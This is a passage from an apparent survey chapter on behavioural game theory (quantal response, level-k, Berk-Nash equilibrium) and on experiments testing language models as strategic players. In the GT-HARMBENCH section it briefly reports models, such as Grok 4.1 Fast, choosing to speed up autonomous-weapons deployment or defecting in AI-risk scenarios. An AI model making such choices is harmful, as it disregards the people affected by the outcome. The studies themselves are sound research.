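McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed that players usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the most common version, a player chooses action a with the logit probability

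P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions b, and u is an action's expected payoff given what the others actually do. As with the error-prone follower in the section on games with a leader, a higher λ means fewer mistakes. If λ is 0, every action is equally likely. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player's probabilities satisfy this formula at the same time. The players therefore make mistakes, but their beliefs are correct and take the others' mistakes into account.

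Every finite game has such an equilibrium. As λ goes to infinity, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria. In almost every game, following the equilibrium continuously from λ = 0 leads to one particular Nash equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, this path leads to both players hunting hare.

Suppose the row player in Matching Pennies gets 13 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. As in Chicken, the higher payoff changes only the other player's mixture in the Nash equilibrium. The column player now shows heads with probability 1/8, and the row player still shows heads half the time. In a QRE, let p and q be the row and column players' probabilities of heads. Heads pays the row player 16q − 2 more than tails, and it pays the column player 2 − 4p more, so

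p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(16q − 2))) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(2 − 4p))).

| | Row shows heads | Column shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| QRE, λ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| QRE, λ = 0.5 | 84% | 33% |
| QRE, λ = 1 | 82% | 22% |
| QRE, λ = 2 | 71% | 15% |
| QRE, λ = 10 | 55% | 13% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| People | 96% | 16% |

The column player's mistakes keep q above 1/8, so heads is the better choice for the row player. Raising a player's payoff for an action therefore makes that player choose it more often, which doesn't happen in the Nash equilibrium.

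### What people do when they play once

The last row of the table comes from Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). They looked for games in which people who play only once behave as Nash equilibrium predicts, then changed the payoffs until the prediction failed. In their symmetric Matching Pennies, each player won either 80 or 40 cents, and 48% of row players chose the action corresponding to heads. When they raised the row player's prize for matching on heads to 320 cents, which is equivalent to the change from 1 to 13, that share rose to 96%. When they lowered the prize to 44 cents, it fell to 8%. Nash equilibrium predicts 50% in all three games.

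In another of their games, two travelers each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant also pays the lower one a fixed amount. Each traveler wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180. When the transfer was 180 cents, about 80% of subjects claimed 180. When it was 5 cents, about 80% claimed 300. The equilibrium is the same in both versions, but failing to undercut costs much less when the transfer is small.

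QRE predicts the direction of these changes, though not always their size. In the Matching Pennies game, QRE puts the row player at no more than 85% for any value of λ. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) found in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* that a QRE with risk-averse players fits the data from a variety of such games very well. But risk aversion can't explain the 96%, because it makes the large prize less attractive.

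Errors can also explain why players pass in centipede experiments. If both players follow the logit rule with λ = 1 in the six-move game between Ann and Bob, the probability of stopping rises from 22% at the first move to 73% at the last.

### Whether any data could refute it

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2003) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE can fit any choice probabilities in any game, provided every action has a positive probability and the errors are flexible enough. In the general form of QRE, each action's payoff gets a random error with an average of zero, and the player picks the action with the highest total. The result holds if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action, but fails if both restrictions apply.

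For example, suppose one action has a payoff of 1 and another has a payoff of 2. The better action has no error. The worse one has an error of +2 90% of the time and −18 the other 10%, which averages zero. The player then chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) reply in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that researchers who use QRE almost always assume independent and identically distributed errors. With two actions, players must then choose the better one with probability at least 1/2, whatever the distribution of the errors. In the game with the payoff of 13, p must therefore be at least 1/2 and q must lie between 1/8 and 1/2. These limits exclude 81% of the possible pairs of probabilities, and the human data fall within them.

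The reply works for that form of the model, and Haile and colleagues had written that their theorem was not a criticism of QRE itself. Their warning still applies to studies that choose λ to fit a single game and then treat the fit as confirmation of the model. A better test is to estimate λ in one game and use it to predict behaviour in another.

M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2018, does not use λ. It requires players to choose an action more often the higher they believe its expected payoff to be. Their beliefs can be wrong, as long as they rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. The result is a set of possible outcomes instead of a single point. In this game, the set is the same range of p and q that independent, identically distributed errors allow.

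### Players who think a few steps ahead

Level-k models assume that players best-respond to their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are correct. The standard illustration is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody should name a higher number. If nobody goes above 67, nobody should go above 44, and so on down to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, the average first guess was about 37, so a player who chose 0 would have been far from the winning number of about 24.

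A level-0 player guesses at random, with an average of 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and guesses 33, and a level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, players instead expect a mixture of all lower levels. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of about 1.5 in many experiments. With that average, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, and guesses 27. The average guess across all levels is 33 or 34.

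With the same average of 1.5, and if indifferent players toss a coin, the model predicts that 89% of row players and 28% of column players will show heads in the game with the payoff of 13. The observed shares were 96% and 16%. The model's prediction for row players is closer than that of any logit QRE, but its prediction for column players is less accurate than that of a QRE with λ = 1.

The weakest part of these models is level 0, because every higher level depends on the analyst's assumption about how an unreflective player behaves. The models also describe first encounters better than later ones, since guesses in Nagel's experiment fell towards 0 as the game was repeated.

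Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer show in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a QRE in which players differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs and underestimate how strongly others respond.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Wrong beliefs can survive experience because players see only the consequences of what they do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs. Those beliefs match everything the player observes, but they may be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently.

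In the entry game, suppose the incumbent would share the market but the entrant expects a price war. The entrant stays out and never discovers its mistake. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would gain by entering.

With three players, wrong beliefs can also sustain outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces. Suppose two business partners earn 1 each while they stay together. Either can end the partnership, and an arbitrator then awards 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. If each partner expects the arbitrator to favour the other, both stay. They can't both be right, but neither finds out because the arbitrator never rules. In a Nash equilibrium they would agree on the probability of each ruling, so at least one would expect more than 1 from ending the partnership.

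Occasional experiments would expose such errors. They may not help a player whose model of the world has no room for the truth.

### The least wrong model

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, allow for such players. Each player has a set of models, indexed by θ, that predict the consequences y of its own actions x. All of them may be wrong. The distance between a model and the truth is a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence,

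K(θ) = Σ σ(x) E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))],

where the sum runs over the player's actions, σ(x) is the probability that it takes action x, Q is the true distribution given what the others do, Q_θ is the model's prediction, and E is the average over the true consequences. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to a belief that gives weight only to the models with the smallest K. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on such models when none of the available ones is true.

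For example, suppose two sellers each sell 12 − 2x + r units on average, where x is the seller's own price and r is the rival's. Each ignores the rival and believes that its sales are a − bx plus normally distributed noise. With normal noise, the model with the smallest K is the least-squares line through the sales data.

Both sellers pay the same cost per unit, which varies around 2. Changes in this cost move their prices together, and each seller also runs its own promotions. A seller loses two sales if it alone raises its price by 1, but only one if both sellers do. If costs and promotions contribute equally to the variation in each price, a line fitted to a seller's sales and its own price shows a loss of 1.5 sales for each price increase of 1. In equilibrium, both sellers believe that demand is 15 − 1.5x, where x is their own price, and charge 6 when the cost is 2.

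The Nash equilibrium price at that cost is 5.33. The sellers' mistake makes customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, and raises each seller's profit from 22.2 to 24. A seller that understood the market would cut its price to 5.50 and earn 24.5. If the sellers ran no promotions, they would charge 7, the price a cartel would choose. Their data would then fit their model perfectly, so the equilibrium would also be self-confirming. With promotions, the data contain evidence against the model, but neither seller considers a model that could explain that evidence.

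Esponda and Pouzo proved that every finite game has a Berk–Nash equilibrium. When the players' sets of models include the truth, Berk–Nash equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium if the data show what every action would lead to, and to self-confirming equilibrium if some consequences remain unknown.

Esponda and Pouzo's learning theorem applies to players who update by Bayes' rule, believe that their environment is stable, maximize only their current payoff, and have small random variations in their payoffs. If these players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will settle. Esponda and Pouzo could guarantee convergence to any given equilibrium only by letting players make optimization mistakes that vanish over time.

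One of their examples shows how a wrong model can keep a player from settling on a single action. A monopolist can charge a price of 2 and sell 34 units on average, or charge 10 and sell 2 units on average. It considers only demand curves that are too flat to fit both averages. If it always charged 10, the curve that best fit its data would make 2 look more profitable, and if it always charged 2, the best-fitting curve would make 10 look more profitable. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 with probability 35/36.

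### What carries over to trained models

A language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the network's score for the token and T is the sampling temperature. This is the logit formula with 1/T in place of λ, but z is a score for text, not an expected payoff. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model more consistent in whatever it already favours, even if that is a bad move. If the model reasons before it answers, the temperature also affects every step of the reasoning, so it doesn't correspond to a single error rate in the final choice.

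Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six language models a version of Goeree and Holt's Matching Pennies. When the payoffs had the same ratios as in the 320-cent game, models that reasoned before answering chose heads as the row player in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the human 96%. The logit rule explains the models' choices poorly. Under the rule, multiplying all payoffs by ten should have the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, but it changed no model's average choice frequency by more than 4.4 percentage points. The rule also predicts an even split when the payoffs favour neither action, but in that case Gemma 4, as the row player, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies.

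Fitting λ to a model's choices avoids confusing it with the temperature setting, but the estimate can still be misleading. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier estimates for seven models. In a bluffing game, 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 recorded moves were defaults that the software had substituted for empty replies, so the published λ reflected the software's defaults rather than the model's choices. For the five models with usable data, λ ranged from 0.53 to 1.11. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as QRE did.

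In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the fitted λ was very close to 0, which would mean the models chose at random, although they cooperated in about 90% of valid replies. Their payoff formula favoured defection, so the fit counted steady cooperation as random error. They also warn that λ depends on the units of the payoffs and that their estimates mix the models' preferences with the effect of sampling temperature.

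*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with a logit response to fixed beliefs and with a level-k model that allows errors, using data from language models and people. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a form of QRE for games between people and AI.

Berk–Nash equilibrium has a closer counterpart in training. Training a network to predict data by maximum likelihood amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the network's predictions. If a pricing agent learns to predict sales from its own past prices and then chooses the price that looks best, it does roughly what the two sellers do, and leaving the rival's price out of its inputs could cause the same mistake. The match is weaker for a language model trained mostly on text written by people, because K weights situations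 by how often the player's own choices lead to them.

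## Whether language-model agents fit the assumptions

The classical theory assumes that players have consistent preferences, choose best responses to their beliefs, and are right about what the others will do. Researchers can test a language model against each assumption separately, because they can ask the same model thousands of questions in fresh conversations, where no answer influences the next.

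### Consistent preferences

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on choices designed around the four axioms of expected utility. Models that answered immediately often violated the axioms, while those that reasoned first complied more often, across families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that there are no grounds for treating a model without reasoning as a rational player in an economic or game-theoretic setting.

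Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was tested with its reasoning switched on. When offered a sure sum or a gamble with stated odds, it chose the option with the higher expected value, and switched almost exactly where the two were equal. But it strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. Savage's theory of subjective probabilities does not allow a general dislike of unknown odds. This result matters more here than the model's good performance with stated odds, because the odds of an opponent's next move in a game are always unknown.

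*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models without reasoning. Each model chose between investment portfolios, described by their average return and risk, and replied with a single letter. No model preferred a portfolio that had both a lower return and a higher risk. On a scale where 1 means perfect transitivity, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the other eleven scored above 0.95.

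The models did much worse when a change in the menu should have made no difference. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 out of 1 for treating them alike, because they chose by position. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results before calculating the other scores. A deployed agent usually sees only one order, so its choices may be less consistent than those scores suggest.

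Adding a third portfolio that was plainly inferior also changed the odds between the original two. Scores for keeping those odds constant ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Under the logit rule described in the previous section, the odds between two actions don't depend on what else is available. When they do, a λ fitted to one menu may predict choices from another badly. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not, which affects its choices mainly when two options are close.

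An inconsistency costs an agent money only if somebody exploits it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) that built money pumps against models with cyclical preferences and Dutch books against models with incoherent probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 50%, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

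The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities don't fit any single probability distribution. A linear program can find the Dutch book with the largest guaranteed loss from the model's answers alone, so the test doesn't require knowing which events happened. Andrews proposes using such tests to evaluate and train models.

The studies Andrews reviews have mixed results. In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods, and its choices were so consistent that shrinking each budget by less than 0.3%, on average, would have removed every contradiction. People were less consistent in comparable experiments, but the test was fairly easy to pass because it used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly satisfy the expected-utility axioms,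 but that some of the goals behind their choices were unappealing. Also in 2025, Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies between logically related forecasts, even in models that reasoned at length.

### Acting on stated beliefs

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs, using four medical diagnosis tasks with 200 cases each. They asked each model to estimate the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

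Yamin and colleagues' main test requires no assumptions about the model's preferences. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one group, and the patients in that group turn out to be ill more often. Its decisions must then use information missing from its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found evidence of this in all 16 combinations of model and task. The effect was largest for Llama 4 Scout, where adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by 15% on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, the average improvement was only 5% to 6%, and those estimates are imprecise.

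*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) seems to point the other way. In this study, models could accept or decline coding contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and was able to complete about half of the contracts. Before each decision, it stated its chance of success. Almost all the decisions were consistent with accepting a contract whenever the stated chance was above some threshold, which could depend on the profit so far.

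The threshold implies a utility function. A model that maximizes average profit should accept any contract with a chance of completion above 50%. If a model's threshold is 70%, losing a dollar must reduce its utility 7/3 times as much as gaining one adds, since 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × 7/3. Every model was risk-averse by this measure, but the prompt had told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing, so some of this caution may come from the instructions.

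The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability and then the decision in the same reply, so a model could see its stated probability when it decided. Their test is also easier to pass, because it accepts decisions consistent with any probability threshold, while models fail Yamin and colleagues' test if their decisions contain any information about the patient beyond the stated probability.

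Neither result means the beliefs are correct. All the models Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, and after eight contracts they still expected to succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also remained overconfident, but it learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although successive Claude models improved.

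The broadest evidence on beliefs comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social-science experiment will produce the higher result. They checked whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could account for all of the model's answers about that case.

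A single belief could largely explain both the probability estimates and the decisions of the most capable models. A belief inferred from such a model's estimates predicted its decisions well, and one inferred from its decisions predicted its estimates. A single stated probability was more than 90% as predictive as all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways. They told a model to act if the probability was above 1/3, if acting was worthwhile when a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or if it would take a bet that won 2 points or lost 1. Each description implies a threshold of 1/3. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet, but this difference was mostly absent in the strongest models.

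A belief can also belong to one running copy rather than to the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates for a case. Two copies with the same weights and the same prompt can therefore enter a game with different beliefs, much like two of Harsanyi's types, except that the difference comes from random sampling rather than evidence about the world.

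None of these three studies tests beliefs about what another player will do, which are the beliefs that matter most in a game. The Werewolf study comes closest, but its models had to judge a player's hidden role rather than predict a move.

### How models play against each other

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. With two agents, one that bids x while the other bids y gets

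2x/(x + y) − x.

In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If each bids 0.1 instead, they get the same shares and each earns 0.9, but either could then earn about 1.2 by raising its bid to 0.35.

When prompted to maximize their profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the equilibrium. With a different prompt and ten rounds, they lowered their bids together and came close to the highest total payoff. But that prompt included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone, an instruction to aim for low bids, and advice to punish anyone who exploited them. The result therefore mainly shows that the agents can carry out a cooperative plan, as in Kang's experiments with a target equilibrium.

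Yao and colleagues also used a Cournot game, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents began at the equilibrium output of 5 units, which earned them 25 each. By round 5 both had cut output to 3.75 and earned 28.1. When the experimenters made one firm overproduce, the other raised its output too, then returned to 3.75 after its rival cut back. Cooperation faded only in the last two rounds. The agents knew the number of rounds, so backward induction would have ruled out cooperation from the start.

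Cooperation among several agents failed when they saw only the total output. Yao and colleagues count this as a departure from rationality, because the total determines every payoff. But classical theory also predicts some difficulty, since a firm that sees only the total can't tell which rival deviated.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how models play against copies of themselves. They told each of thirteen models that the other player was a copy of it and that it should maximize its own reward. The copies played once, without communicating, in seven types of two-player game with two to ten actions. Scores measure the players' total payoff, with 1 for the highest possible, −1 for the lowest possible, and 0 for the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players use the same strategy).

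Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 almost everywhere, and Gemini scored 1 in five of the seven types. Agents can sometimes score above 0 while still playing an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, two copies score 0 if both hunt hare and 1 if both hunt stag. Both outcomes are equilibria, but hunting stag is better for both players. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a stricter test, because any score above 0 requires some cooperation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 there, and most of the eleven small open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65.

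The small models had the most trouble when the copies needed to choose different actions. Several scored below −0.5 in such games, because both copies tended to make the same choice. The small models also did badly in games between two teams of two or three agents. When each agent had three actions, almost every model scored below 0 in almost every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and GPT-5.6 out of the team games to save money, so it isn't known whether stronger models also do badly in them.

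Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, put 15 models into 1,535 stories about risks from AI, each built on one of six simple games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude 4.5 Opus chose to accept the limits. When each model played against itself, it missed the outcome with the highest total payoff in 39% of cases on average. These are the shares of games in which selected models reached that outcome:

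| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 71% | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

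The benchmark measures social benefit rather than rationality, so a model that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as a failure even though defection is its dominant action. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a pair that misses the best outcome also misses the better of the game's two pure-strategy equilibria.

One of Cobben and colleagues' follow-up experiments offers indirect evidence about whether models choose best responses to their beliefs about an opponent. The experiment added descriptions of messages or contracts between the players to the stories. In Chicken, when models read that the other side would swerve, they often went straight, which is the best response to that belief. Because both sides did this, crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. A mediator who privately recommended an action to each player worked much better, raising the share of best outcomes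 across all six games from 62% to 93%.

### Why the models play as they do

Models might behave this way because they have memorized textbook games, became cooperative through training, are playing against copies of themselves, or are influenced by how the prompt describes the game. The evidence is strongest for prompt effects because several experiments changed the prompt without changing the underlying game.

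Cobben and colleagues compared how models played the Prisoner's Dilemma when it was presented as a story and when they saw only the payoffs. With the stories, the models cooperated with each other in 47% of games. With only the payoffs, they chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken reduced the share of best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points.

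In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found that advice in the prompt can also change how models play. Four models first played short games in which defecting is the equilibrium, and another model summarized the lessons for them. In a later ten-round game, where players could contribute to a common pot and punish those who didn't, agents given these lessons earned 27.4% less than agents that had played no earlier games. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with empty advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the agents earned more than either group, so the lessons caused the lower earnings rather than the earlier games.

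Models may defect when they see only the payoffs because they remember the Prisoner's Dilemma and its solution, which appear in many textbooks. They may also work out that defection is dominant, which is easy to do from a payoff table, or defect because a bare table leaves out the consequences for third parties that a story suggests. None of these experiments separates the three explanations. One way to do so would be to change the payoffs so that defection is the wrong answer and see whether models still choose it. In Sinishaw and colleagues' two-player games, models scored about as well with ten actions as with two. This is weak evidence against simple recall, because textbooks rarely print games that large, though a model could still recognize the type of game.

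The differences between developers are consistent with cooperativeness that comes from training. In Cobben and colleagues' results, Anthropic's models reached the best outcome most often, followed by Meta's and then OpenAI's. Capability doesn't explain this order, since the tiny Llama 3.2 3B did better overall than GPT-5.2. Cooperation is also fragile in some models. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best outcomes by 15 to 30 percentage points for the GPT-5 family and several others, but hardly changed it for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

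It is harder to tell how much comes from the similarity of copies. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that it faced a copy, so their experiment can't separate reasoning about copies from a general tendency to cooperate. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best outcomes was only six percentage points lower than when models played themselves. Madmoun and Lahlou found a much larger gap in a four-player Stag Hunt without communication. Groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time. That gap may reflect similarity, but may also reflect which models were in each group. Letting the players exchange a single word had a larger effect, raising cooperation to 96.7% and 100%.

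### Whether better models will fit the theory better

According to UK AISI, current predictions of how powerful AI systems will behave combine extrapolation from today's models with calculations of optimal strategies, with or without limits on computing power. How much weight each method deserves depends on whether agents become more like classical players as they improve.

The case for expecting agents to become coherent is that exploitable behaviour can lose money. If a competitor can use a money pump on a trading agent, the agent's owner has a reason to retrain or replace it. The best evidence is Smolin and Wilder's finding that answers become more coherent as models become more capable. For the strongest models they tested, a statistical model could even predict decisions in an area, and under a description, that it had never seen. Andrews also cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and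 colleagues trained a model only to forecast events accurately, and its forecasts became more consistent with one another. So coherence can be a by-product of training for good performance.

The pressure to remove exploitable behaviour corrects only mistakes that leave someone worse off, so it doesn't correct a model that chooses between two identical portfolios by their position. It also doesn't always favour equilibrium play. A model that cooperates with everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses to defectors, but an owner who runs both players would prefer them to cooperate. And since the axioms don't require selfishness, greater coherence doesn't by itself predict defection.

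Others would say that prompts, training and copying make the classical player the wrong starting point for language models. Their best evidence is the change from 47% cooperation to 91% equilibrium play when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories, because no fixed preference over the listed payoffs can produce both results. A defender of the theory can reply that the stories change the payoffs, because a defence minister may also fear an accidental war. As with the Allais choices, this reply preserves the axioms, but the theory then predicts nothing until the analyst knows how each prompt changes the payoffs.

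Training raises a similar difficulty, because it can change a model's preferences without making them less consistent. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have attitudes to risk that they chose, and its later choices closely matched those targets. An analyst can't tell from the axioms which attitude a developer has installed. Copying causes a different problem, because copies of a model may not randomize independently, as with the taxis that all ran on one model.

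These two views make different predictions about prompt effects. If better models approach the classical ideal, their choices should depend less on a game's description. This seems to be happening for irrelevant details. Shuffling the order of the options in Cobben and colleagues' coordination games lowered the models' scores by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Yet the GPT-5 models were among those that changed most when the stories included payoffs. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning, which improved compliance with the axioms, also made models respond more strongly to prompts about emotion. When they told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth much more on average than the sure sum.
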